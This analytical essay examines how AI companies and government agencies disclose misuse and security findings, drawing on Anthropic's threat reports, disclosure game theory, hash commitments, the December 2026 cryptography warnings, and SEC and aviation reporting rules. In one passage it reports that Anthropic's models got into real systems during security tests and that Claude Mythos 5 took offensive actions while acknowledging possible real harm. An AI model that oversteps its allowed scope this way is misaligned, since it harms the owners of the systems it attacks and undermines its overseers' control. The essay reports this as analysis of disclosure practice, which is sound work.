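| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus, chikungunya | Safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The scientists' supplier of AI access sent refused requests to a competitor's model, and Claude later helped to edit related research. |
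| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Safeguards kept the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. |
| How pox viruses evade the immune system | Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, and software to design new ones | The work went ahead largely unimpeded. |
| Redesigning toxins | The work went ahead largely unimpeded. |

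Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. It described them as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In its conclusions, it took the cases as evidence that states of concern supported significant dual-use research, and that people doing this work routinely got around its access controls. It said the cases were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

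Anthropic had also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts and said most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse.

The coverage varied a lot. The headline of Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press article, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, is fairly close to the report. "Could have supported" describes what someone might do with the research and leaves open what the scientists wanted. But the article's first sentence attributes the misuse, including the biological research, to "bad actors". The article later includes Anthropic's point that the research could also lead to better vaccines.

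Three other headlines included the hedge "possible", among them CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) and Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* in the New York Times. "Possible efforts to build" weapons is stronger than research that "could have supported" them, because it suggests that investigators suspected an actual attempt. Volz also refers to "potential plots", but explains in the second paragraph that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the purpose was legitimate.

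Salon's headline, "Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons", had no hedge and attributed to Anthropic a claim the company had expressly declined to make. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, for the technology site HotHardware, likewise treated the attempts as established. A photo caption in the same article described scientists "caught using Claude to develop potential bio weapons", but the first sentence mentioned only "potentially dangerous biological research", so people who read only the headline saw a much more serious accusation than the one in the first sentence.

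The word "caught" in Campbell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, suggests guilt without stating what the scientists did, because people get caught doing something wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) also had a strong headline, but the article reported that Anthropic had withheld names and countries and did not claim that the scientists intended harm. Press coverage of the same report could therefore keep its qualifications.

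In CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips mistakenly wrote that Anthropic's search had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", when most of them were ordinary projects. The story also quotes Anthropic's line that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers between paragraphs on biology, although Anthropic wrote it about hacking.

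Some of the errors made the cases sound less serious. Several outlets wrote that Anthropic had "blocked" the misuse. Anthropic did eventually ban the accounts, but in three of the five cases Claude had already given the scientists much of the help they wanted. In the chikungunya case, the platform's operator was back within days of the ban. The same headline could make readers worry too much about the scientists while also trusting the safeguards too much.

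### How far Anthropic's framing invited the stronger reading

The word "malicious" in the press coverage came from Anthropic. Its report opened by describing operations in which "threat actors tried to use Claude for malicious activity", and said Anthropic had a responsibility to disclose "malicious misuse", a phrase that the Associated Press and Salon both quoted. The description fits the criminals and spies elsewhere in the report, but it also covers the biologists, whom Anthropic says it isn't accusing of intending harm. Anthropic also put them in a section titled "Detecting and countering biological misuse of AI".

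Its main sentence about the cases had the same problem. Anthropic introduced them as people using its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The wording is accurate, but "biological weapons" is the part a headline writer will keep. According to the IPCC's guidance for its authors, readers may interpret words for likelihood differently when the consequences seem serious, as they do with biological weapons.

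In the most suggestive passage, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated actors can disguise harmful work as legitimate science. It gave the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme in which most researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. It then wrote, "Those are the kinds of interactions that we report here." A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic suspected a weapons programme.

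The example also shows that the disclaimer covers only the scientists' intentions. A scientist who means no harm can still work for a government that does. Anthropic never gave a probability for that, and "we do not assert" could mean any probability below the level at which it would assert the claim. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, was clearer when he told Volz that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". He added that this kind of work at a military institution was concerning.

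Two experts who had reviewed the report before its release also read it in the stronger way. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told the New York Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, spoke of "bad actors" trying to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. Weber and Monarez may have known something that Anthropic didn't publish, but if they relied only on the report, its disclaimers didn't prevent the stronger reading even among expert reviewers.

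Other specialists were more cautious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who said that nobody could tell from the cases whether or how the research was related to a weapons programme. The pathogens were existing public health threats, so studying them wasn't suspicious in itself. Military institutes also do defensive work, and the US military funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge the cases, Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications, their institutions' affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme.

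Koblentz thought the scientists' efforts to get around Anthropic's controls might reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme. The scientists might also have wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke anonymously, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues already had.

Some invented numbers help to weigh these signs. Suppose 2% of the biologists who reach Claude from blocked countries work for a weapons programme. Honest biologists there also have to get around the block, so getting around it barely changes the 2%. Suppose also that 60% of the weapons scientists work at military institutes, compared with 10% of the others. Among 1,000 biologists, 12 weapons scientists and 98 others would then work at military institutes, and the chance that any one of these 110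 people works on weapons is about 11%.

An 11% chance is a good reason to block a request, because a mistake could do enormous harm, but a poor reason to claim publicly that someone is building a weapon. Stronger signs would raise the estimate. In the toxin case, for example, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. That instruction is harder to explain by a wish for better software, though scientists sometimes hide unpublished work from rivals.

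The bans add very little evidence. Anthropic said it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, and those rules would also have justified banning someone in the same place who used it for something harmless.

Anthropic's framing explains much of the coverage, especially the references to bad actors and the prominence of bioweapons. The headlines in Salon and HotHardware still went further than the report, which does not state that anyone was developing or trying to build a biological weapon. The company also had a reason to emphasise the danger, because it used the cases to argue that AI companies should offer their most advanced biology tools only to vetted users. A suspected weapons programme supports that argument better than a scientist using a VPN does. The argument may still be right, because it depends mainly on how hard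 it is to tell the two apart.

A version that put the uncertainty first might have read:

"Scientists used Claude in countries where we don't offer it. Their biology work could help make medicines or weapons, and we don't know whether any of it was for weapons. Our safeguards blocked the first request we found and limited one researcher to weaker models. In the other three cases, Claude gave the scientists much of the help they asked for."

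A journalist could still write an alarming headline from this, but it would more likely be about the safeguards. That may be one reason a company would hesitate to publish this.

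## Making a claim checkable when details must be withheld

Careful wording doesn't help much if readers think the writer has a reason to mislead them. Anthropic's biology cases supported its argument for vetting users, so a sceptic could suspect the company of choosing or slanting them for that purpose, and can't read the logs to check.

### How much detail an interested speaker can convey

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of this problem. A speaker knows something that a listener has to act on, but the two want somewhat different things. The speaker gives up nothing by talking, and the listener can't check what the speaker says.

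In the simplest version, the truth is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a misuse report, it could be how serious an attack was. Readers want their response to match the truth, and their loss is the square of the gap between the two. The company wants the response to be higher than the truth by *b*, the bias, and its loss is the square of the gap between the response and that higher target.

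Suppose the company gains from alarm and has a bias of 0.05, or five points on a scale of 100. If readers believed exact figures, a company that found an attack of severity 40 would report 45. Readers who expected this would subtract five, so the company would report 50, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Broad categories can survive, because exaggerating by a whole category would move readers further than the company wants. The largest number of categories that readers can believe is the largest whole number *N* for which:

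*2N(N − 1)b < 1*

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the company can credibly use three. They have unequal widths:

| Message | True severity (out of 100) | Readers' best response |
|---|---|---|
| "Mild" | 0–13 | 7 |
| "Moderate" | 13–47 | 30 |
| "Severe" | 47–100 | 73 |

The company that found an attack of severity 40 wants readers to respond at 45. If it truthfully calls the attack "moderate", they respond at 30, which is 15 points too low. If it calls the attack "severe", they respond at 73, which is 28 points too high, so the company does better by telling the truth.

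If the bias is 0.25 or more, even two categories fail, and readers learn nothing from anything the company says. To use ten categories, the company would need a bias below about 0.0056, or roughly half a point out of 100. These are upper limits, because readers might also ignore a company that could have informed them.

A company that wants more alarm is most precise about mild cases, so readers can learn more when it calls a case minor. Anthropic placed a Kenyan network of fake political posts in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and that rating is easy to believe because critics accuse the company of exaggerating. When a company wants to hide a failure in its own product, readers can learn more from what it admits.

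The model assumes that readers know the bias and that the company speaks only once. A company that publishes reports every few months has a reputation to protect, so it may be more honest than the model predicts. But its readers may misjudge its bias. If they think the bias is 25 points when it is five, they will ignore warnings that could have helped them.

### Evidence and silence

Evidence that readers can check removes this limit, because a company can't add five points to a document it can't forge. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under ideal conditions, a speaker who can hide evidence but not fake it ends up revealing everything.

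Suppose the strength of companies' evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers assume that a silent company has average evidence, 50. Every company above 50 then shows its evidence. Readers now know that silent companies are below 50, with an average of 25, so those above 25 show theirs too. This continues until only the weakest company stays silent, and readers take silence as a sign of the weakest possible evidence.

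In practice, a company may have a good reason to stay silent. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process stops early if some speakers might have nothing to disclose, and the same happens if some have evidence they can't safely publish. Suppose half of all companies have such a reason, their evidence is as strong as everyone else's on average, and readers can't tell which companies they are. Readers' estimate for a silent company settles at about 41. Any company with evidence weaker than that can stay silent and hide among those with a good reason. If only a tenth of companies had a good reason, the estimate would settle at about 24.

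So secrecy for good reasons also protects companies with weak cases, and the resulting suspicion hurts companies with strong ones. A company with a strong case therefore gains by showing that its case is strong.

### Three reasons for being vague

When a company writes that criminals attacked "a hospital in southern Europe", readers can't tell why the hospital isn't named. The company may not know which hospital it was, may be protecting the hospital's privacy, or may fear that the name would lead other criminals to a weakness the hospital hasn't fixed.

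In some of its September 2026 cases, Anthropic made clear why a detail was missing. It wrote that it couldn't attribute the work on a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon to any specific entity, so readers know that it lacked the evidence to name one. In another case, hackers reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic didn't name the airline or explain the omission, so readers have to guess that it was protecting a victim.

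In the biology section, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, as well as "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved". It cited the risk to the scientists, which explains the missing names, but it more likely withheld the techniques because someone could use them. It did name the chikungunya virus, so it isn't obvious how it decided what to withhold.

A statement should give the reason for each important omission, because different reasons call for different kinds of checks and remain valid for different lengths of time.

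| Reason | What a company might write | When it can say more | How others can check until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | "We don't know which group did this." | When investigators learn more | By reading the evidence so far |
| Dangerous detail | "We know which program has the flaw, but attackers could use its name." | When most users have installed a fix | Through a test by outside experts or a published commitment |
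| Protecting people | "We know who the victim is and are keeping the name private." | When the person agrees, or never | Through a confidential reviewer |

A company with weak evidence could falsely claim that the details are dangerous. But if it writes "we know the name and are withholding it", a reviewer can later show that the statement was false, which they couldn't do if the company had left the gap unexplained. Occasionally the reason itself reveals too much. For example, "We can't name the victim while it negotiates with the attackers" discloses the negotiation, so the company should write only that it is protecting the victim.

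### Publishing indicators

Indicators of compromise are the easiest evidence to publish without releasing the logs. Anthropic's September 2026 report, unlike its November 2025 report, lists them for many cases.

A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. They talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic listed web domains, a network address, a server, app packages and the apps' brand names. It limited the list to infrastructure that it believed the studio controlled and that would be useful to others. It stated this limit only for the dating apps, so readers shouldn't assume that it applied the same rule elsewhere. It sent Apple and Google the publishers' identities and details of how the apps had avoided detection by app store reviewers. This division is sensible because those details mainly help the two companies that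 can remove the apps, and could teach other studios the same tricks.

Anthropic published a sample of the roughly 70 sites in the French advertising agency's fake news network and made the full list available separately. It also reported that on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. A journalist with the site names can look for those articles and compare the times. Finding them would support the claim that one group ran the sites, but wouldn't show that Claude wrote anything.

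Most indicators can show that a server existed and was used in an attack, which is enough for a company checking whether it was a victim. They rarely show what AI contributed, so they do little to support the claims about AI that attract the most attention.

Indicators also need labels. In a case about a commercial surveillance platform, Anthropic listed hashtags that the platform tracked and warned that they "are not indicators of the actor". Without the warning, a social network might have acted against the people under surveillance. Indicators should also be dated, because an innocent customer may later use the same network address. Anthropic wrote that it had seen the dating studio's address in April 2026.

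Some indicators go out of date quickly. The Russian espionage group in the September report had AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a fingerprint of one version wouldn't match the next, though it would still help a victim search past records. Independent reports of the same activity stay useful as evidence for longer. Anthropic noted that Microsoft had published its own report in July on the method the group used to steal data from hotel guests.

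OpenAI has named some of the websites and accounts behind operations in its misuse reports and shared other indicators with industry partners. Google's threat intelligence group has put indicators in a collection on its own security platform, which people must register to see. Anthropic combines public lists with private sharing.

A public list of indicators reaches small hospitals that have no agreement with an AI company, but it also shows attackers which servers to abandon. The company can reduce this problem by sharing the list with likely victims a few days before publishing it. If only partners can see the list, the public has almost nothing to check, though a partner can complain if the indicators are useless.

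### Committing to a hidden finding

Sometimes even an indicator would reveal too much. A company that has found an unfixed flaw in popular software can't publish the flaw, but it can use a hash function to prove later that it knew about it. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, which is always 64 characters long with SHA-256, a common choice. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to make two files with the same string.

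The company takes these steps:

1. It writes a document that describes the flaw precisely and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It runs the document through the hash function and publishes the result, somewhere that others can record the date.
3. It keeps the document exactly as it was.
4. Once users have had time to install a fix, it publishes the document, including the random characters.
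5. Anyone can then hash the document and check that the result matches the one published earlier.

The random characters prevent guessing. If the document contained only a program's name, an attacker could hash the names of a thousand popular programs and see which one matched. With the random characters, the attacker would have to guess those too, and there are far too many possibilities to try.

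A matching hash proves that the document existed, in exactly this form, when the company published the hash. It doesn't prove that the document is true, that the company discovered the flaw itself, that AI helped, or that this was the company's only guess. A company unsure which of ten groups was behind an attack could publish ten hashes, each for a document accusing a different group, and later reveal only the document that turned out to be right. To rule this out, the company should say how many hashes it has published and promise to reveal all the documents by a certain date or after a certain event.

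Anthropic used this method in April 2026, when it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Many of the flaws had no fix yet, so the company published hashes of its findings and planned to release the findings themselves after maintainers had time to respond.

Software flaws suit this method because, once the document is published, anyone can test the flaw on an old copy of the program. Claims about misuse are harder to check. Suppose a company commits in June to a document that accuses three people in Lisbon, and publishes it in December. Readers learn that the company believed this in June, but they still can't tell whether it was right. The commitment does stop the company from changing its account in between, or claiming afterwards that it had known all along.

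The document also has to be specific enough that it could be proven wrong. "A flaw in a widely used program could let attackers in" is too vague, because some flaw would eventually match it.

### Confidential review

An outside reviewer can examine material withheld from the public, including logs and victims' names, and then publish a conclusion that leaves out the dangerous or private details.

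A reviewer's approval is stronger evidence for a claim when the reviewer is less likely to approve a false one. Suppose readers think a claim is 50% likely to be true, and the reviewer would approve a true claim 95% of the time. If the reviewer would approve a false claim only 10% of the time, approval raises the probability to about 90%. If that rate is 60%, because the company pays the reviewer's fee and picks the documents, approval raises the probability only to about 61%.

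Crawford and Sobel's model gives another reason to use a reviewer. A reviewer with a bias of one point out of 100 could credibly use seven categories, while the company in the earlier example could use only three. The reviewer can therefore tell readers more, even if neither publishes any evidence.

A good review needs a reviewer who can choose which records to see and is free to publish a disagreement. It should also state what the reviewer didn't see. The reviewer can say whether material withheld from the public supports or weakens the claim, as METR did when it wrote that withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

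A competitor can sometimes do part of this job. Anthropic found the Kenyan network after OpenAI tipped it off that the same user, whom OpenAI had banned, was back on OpenAI's platform. A rival has little reason to help another company exaggerate, though both may benefit if the public thinks AI is powerful.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent case tested most of these methods. For two weeks in November 2026, rumours spread that an AI model had broken widely used encryption, including false claims about RSA, a method that protects much of the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of such systems. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that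 the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced another disclosure by AI companies. Their joint statement described "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" but no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

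Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the warning was about Anthropic's lattice papers. In its guidance, the NSA also told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. The NSA didn't say that anyone had weakened these methods, but a reader trying to identify the broken algorithm could easily have mistaken the list for an answer.

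On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that settled who had made the discoveries but left much else open.

| Question | What the companies wrote | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| What is weak? | The mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" | The names of the algorithms |
| How serious is it? | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | How much work an attack would take, and whether it needs a quantum computer |
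| What is safe? | The US standards agency NIST's post-quantum standards | Which older algorithms are unaffected |
| Who found it? | Researchers at each company, separately, while testing unreleased models | Whether they found the same weaknesses |
| When? | "In recent months" | The exact dates |
| What did they do? | "Promptly" told the US government, and moved up the switch of their own systems to the first half of 2027 | How soon they told it |

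The companies said they were withholding their methods and exact discovery timelines. They also left out the algorithms' names without directly saying so. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A reader can infer that publishing the methods would be dangerous, but it is less clear why publishing the dates would be. Without the dates, outsiders can't check whether "promptly" meant two days or two months.

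Moving their own systems sooner is better evidence than the wording, because it costs money and outsiders will be able to see some of it. It is weaker evidence about these particular weaknesses, since both companies would have had to switch eventually.

The best outside support came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, two days before the companies' statement. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid. He confirmed that it affected algorithms in use and was separate from the lattice research, but wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

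The centre sells no AI models, so its statement makes it much less likely that the companies invented or badly misunderstood the result. But the centre heard about the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't explain how anyone had verified it. He also left it to the NSA to say who had made the discovery. The link to Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the companies themselves, which wrote that the US announcement referred to their findings. Whitehouse spoke of "a discovery" and the companies of "weaknesses", so outsiders don't know how many weaknesses were found.

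Even the reassurances differ. The US agencies ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread, which does not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets. The companies ruled out an immediate threat to the public. Whitehouse said that there was no immediate threat, and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. These statements may describe the same judgement, but a bank or an embassy would want to know which wording is exact.

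Secrecy made it hard for other experts to help. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They could well be right, since a weakness may fall far short of a practical break. But they could search only public information, and the evidence was secret, so readers could learn very little from their failure to find any. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that a lack of solid information leads to panic, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk.

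There is a good case for withholding the names, because attackers could use them to decide what to study. Suppose there are eight widely used algorithms, one of them weak, and a hostile laboratory has time to study two. Its chance of studying the weak one is 25% without the name and 100% with it. Defenders gain less from the name if they are going to replace all eight. But replacing them takes years. In Britain's timetable, the deadline for even the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Meanwhile, a company with a thousand systems would like to know which to fix first.

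Denials can also reveal a withheld name. If officials say that seven of the eight algorithms are safe and decline to comment on the eighth, they have identified it. Before they take questions, they need to decide which algorithms they will discuss.

Anthropic had been able to disclose more in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a weakened version of the common cipher AES, and described Anthropic's attacks on both. Neither attack affected systems in use. Before publishing the lattice papers, Anthropic showed its results to a group of outside cryptographers and the US government.

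How easily outsiders can check such a result depends on the kind of attack. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers keys and forges signatures. A computer-checked proof can help verify a subtler result like the AES speed-up, but human experts still have to check that the theorem means what the authors think it means.

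A company can demonstrate a full attack without revealing its method by forging a signature on a random message chosen by an outsider. The forgery would still reveal which algorithm is weak, so in December the companies could have done this only in front of a confidential reviewer. If their result speeds up an attack but leaves it far too slow to run, they couldn't demonstrate it this way, and a reviewer would have to check the mathematics.

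The companies could have made their statement easier to check later without helping an attacker. For example, they could have added:

"We know which algorithms are affected and are withholding their names because attackers could use them. Here is a hash of our full technical account, with the dates when we made and reported each discovery. We will publish the account when the affected systems have moved to the new standards, and will review this decision every six months."

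The regular review exists because secrecy may stop being useful before everyone has switched. The companies acknowledged that laboratories outside America also do research. Once a rival has found the same weakness, not naming it mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

### CISA's "numerous" incidents

In the same week as the encryption warnings, CISA published an advisory on attackers' use of AI. Its main claim was that the agency had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks, which use AI agents to automate stages of an attack (as quoted in Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The incidents affected federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure.

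CISA was specific about the tools involved, which Greig reports included Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. Security teams can look for signs of those tools, so the advisory is more useful to defenders than the cryptography statement. CISA also based its claim on incidents it responded to itself, rather than on press reports.

But "numerous" could mean 12 or 1,200. A spokesperson declined to say exactly how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. Readers don't know whether CISA lacked a reliable count, thought the number would help attackers, or wanted to protect the agencies.

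None of these reasons seems to rule out a rough figure. A total doesn't identify any victim unless it is very small. Attackers would learn little from it, since they already know whom they have attacked. If CISA was unsure of the number, it could have given a minimum. Even private security firms gave Reuters a range, saying they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier.

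The missing number matters more because Greig's article goes on to list recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others. It doesn't say that AI tools caused them all, but a reader who has just seen "numerous" may count every one as an example.

A useful count would also need a definition. A single campaign that hits 40 agencies could be one incident or 40, and "involving" could mean that AI agents carried out most of an attack or that investigators found the tool on one server. This was the main fault of the paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware attacks. CISA could have avoided it, and still protected its victims, with a sentence like this one, in which the numbers are invented:

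"Since September we have confirmed at least 30 separate intrusions in which attackers ran one of these tools inside a victim's network. At least eight were at federal agencies, which we are not naming while they repair their systems."

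## Early statements, corrections and reporting duties

A statement such as "at least 30 intrusions" remains correct if investigators later find more. Aviation investigators, drug regulators and stock-market regulators all use early statements like this. They publish what is known so far, or require others to report it, with the gaps marked and the rest added later.

### Facts first, cause later

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A month later the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary report describing the flight and the damage. The board had concluded from marks on the panel that four bolts were missing before the panel moved. It did not give the probable cause until June 2025, when it found that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance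 and oversight.

Regulators grounded similar planes for inspection the day after the accident, so airlines could make their aircraft safer without waiting 17 months. Inspectors could look for missing bolts without knowing who had left them out. International rules follow the same logic. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

The NTSB also limits what the companies involved may say. In June 2024 Boeing told journalists how it thought the bolts had gone missing. The board accused Boeing of releasing confidential information and speculating about the cause, and cut off its access to the investigation's findings. When an AI company investigates its own model, there is nobody to stop it from explaining the cause too soon.

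When Anthropic first reported in July 2026 that its models had got into real systems during security tests, it called the incidents closer to a failure of testing infrastructure and procedures than a failure of alignment, according to dpa (2026). In September it called Claude's actions "misaligned", though within a narrow scope. It had run a test using a transcript edited to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The July explanation was partly right, but Anthropic could have reported only the misconfiguration that connected the models to the internet, and waited for the results of that test before saying how much the models were to blame.

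An early report can lead people to blame someone even if it doesn't state a cause. After an Air India crash killed 260 people in June 2025, India's investigators reported that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position just after take-off. They also reported that one pilot had asked the other why he cut off the fuel, and that the other had denied doing so. They gave no cause and didn't identify the speakers, but many news stories soon suggested that a pilot had crashed the plane on purpose. Similarly, a misuse report that names a suspect's employer can lead readers to blame the employer, even if the report doesn't accuse it of anything.

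The FDA, which regulates medicines as well as food, goes further and publishes a quarterly list of drugs that may have a newly noticed safety problem, based on reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers. It warns that a listing doesn't mean it has found that the drug causes the problem. The agency also states in each entry what it is doing about the problem, and updates this as its review continues.

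One FDA listing, for the third quarter of 2023, included suicidal thoughts and inhaling stomach contents during surgery as possible risks of the group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that includes Ozempic. In November 2024 the FDA added a warning about the second risk to the drugs' labels. It found no evidence that the drugs cause suicidal thoughts, and in January 2026 it asked manufacturers to remove an older warning about suicidal thoughts from the weight-loss versions. The FDA didn't have to retract the listing, because it had never claimed that either suspicion was true.

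Publishing unconfirmed suspicions works better for products than for people. A hospital could use a notice that a company is checking whether a coding tool leaks passwords. A quarterly list of people whom a company suspects of hacking would harm those who are innocent, even with a disclaimer.

### Four business days

Since December 2023, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has required companies listed on US stock markets to file a public notice of any material cyber incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The notice is due within four business days of the company deciding that the incident is material. The company must also make that decision without unreasonable delay, so it can't postpone the notice indefinitely.

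If the company doesn't know something the notice should contain, it has to say so and file an amendment within four business days of learning the answer. The US attorney general can allow a delay if publication would endanger national security or public safety.

| Early document | What it contains | What it leaves out | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation preliminary report | The flight, the damage, and results of tests so far | The cause | A final report, if possible within a year |
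| FDA quarterly list | The drug, the possible risk, and what the FDA is doing | Any finding that the drug causes the harm | An updated entry |
| SEC incident notice | What happened, when, how far it spread, and its likely effect on the company | Technical details that would hamper the response | An amendment within four business days of learning a missing fact |

At first, some companies filed these notices before deciding whether an incident was material. In May 2024 an SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to use a different section of the form in such cases. Otherwise, investors might have treated minor incidents as serious or ignored the notices. An AI company could likewise publish confirmed cases and early suspicions on separate pages.

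### When vagueness misleads

In 2020 hackers linked to Russia hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, and used it to break into the systems of many SolarWinds customers. Four technology companies later discovered that the hackers had accessed their systems. In October 2024 the SEC charged all four with misleading investors, and they settled. Security Magazine's *4 organizations charged with misleading cyber disclosures* lists the fines.

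| Company | What it told investors | What it knew | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Breaches were something that could happen | Two intrusions had already happened, and gigabytes of data had gone | $4 million |
| Check Point | General remarks about intrusions, much like those from before the breach | Intruders had used the Orion flaw to get in | $995,000 |
| Avaya | Intruders had read a "limited number" of emails | They had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
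| Mimecast | Intruders had taken some source code and login details | They had taken at least half of the code in three areas, and reached encrypted login details for about 31,000 customers | $990,000 |

Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* distinguishes two kinds of fault. Unisys and Check Point kept using generic or hypothetical language after they knew about a real breach, while Avaya and Mimecast admitted a breach but left out important details.

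A company can mislead readers in these ways without writing a false sentence. "Hackers could break into our systems" is still true the day after hackers break in, but readers will assume that it hasn't happened. An AI company would similarly mislead people if it wrote that criminals "may try" to misuse its model a week after it had banned some for doing so. Avaya's mistake is easier to make. The intruders may well have read only a few emails, but a reader would assume they got nothing else.

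Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented. According to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*, they accused the agency of making rules through enforcement and of relying on immaterial details. This objection has some merit, because the SEC also faulted Avaya for not mentioning that a state was probably behind the intrusion, which matters less to most investors than what the intruders took. If companies expect a fine for any omission, they will publish every detail they have, including doubtful ones. The objection is much weaker for Unisys, which could have fixed its statement by changing "could" to "did".

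The fines were also small. Suppose an honest notice would cost a company $30 million in lost contracts, and the SEC catches one misleading notice in ten. A fine would have to exceed $300 million to deter the company from misleading, unless lawsuits and angry customers added enough to its losses. The SEC has since become less aggressive, and in November 2025 it dropped its case against SolarWinds itself.

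### What companies tell investors about AI

The SEC's rules also require companies to describe their material risks in annual and quarterly filings, including risks from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies had warned of the kinds of AI harm that later occurred. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems involved in incidents. Claude models sorted the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder checked samples. The researchers had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

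In half of those incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before nor after. In 44.5% it mentioned the risk both times, and in only 5.2% it added the risk afterwards. One example from November 2024 is Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

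Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news or elections. This is roughly in line with the rule, which requires a company to disclose what matters to its investors. Harm to other people counts only if it leads to lost sales, fines or lawsuits. An undisclosed harm in this study is therefore not evidence that a company broke the law.

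The figure for disclosed risks is also generous, because a warning only had to name the right type of risk to count. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Without those, companies had given a more specific warning in perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the incidents. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves, and they revised a warning to reflect the incident in only 1% of cases. In many of the other cases, companies still described the risk as hypothetical after it had occurred, as Unisys did, though usually the SEC wouldn't consider the event material.

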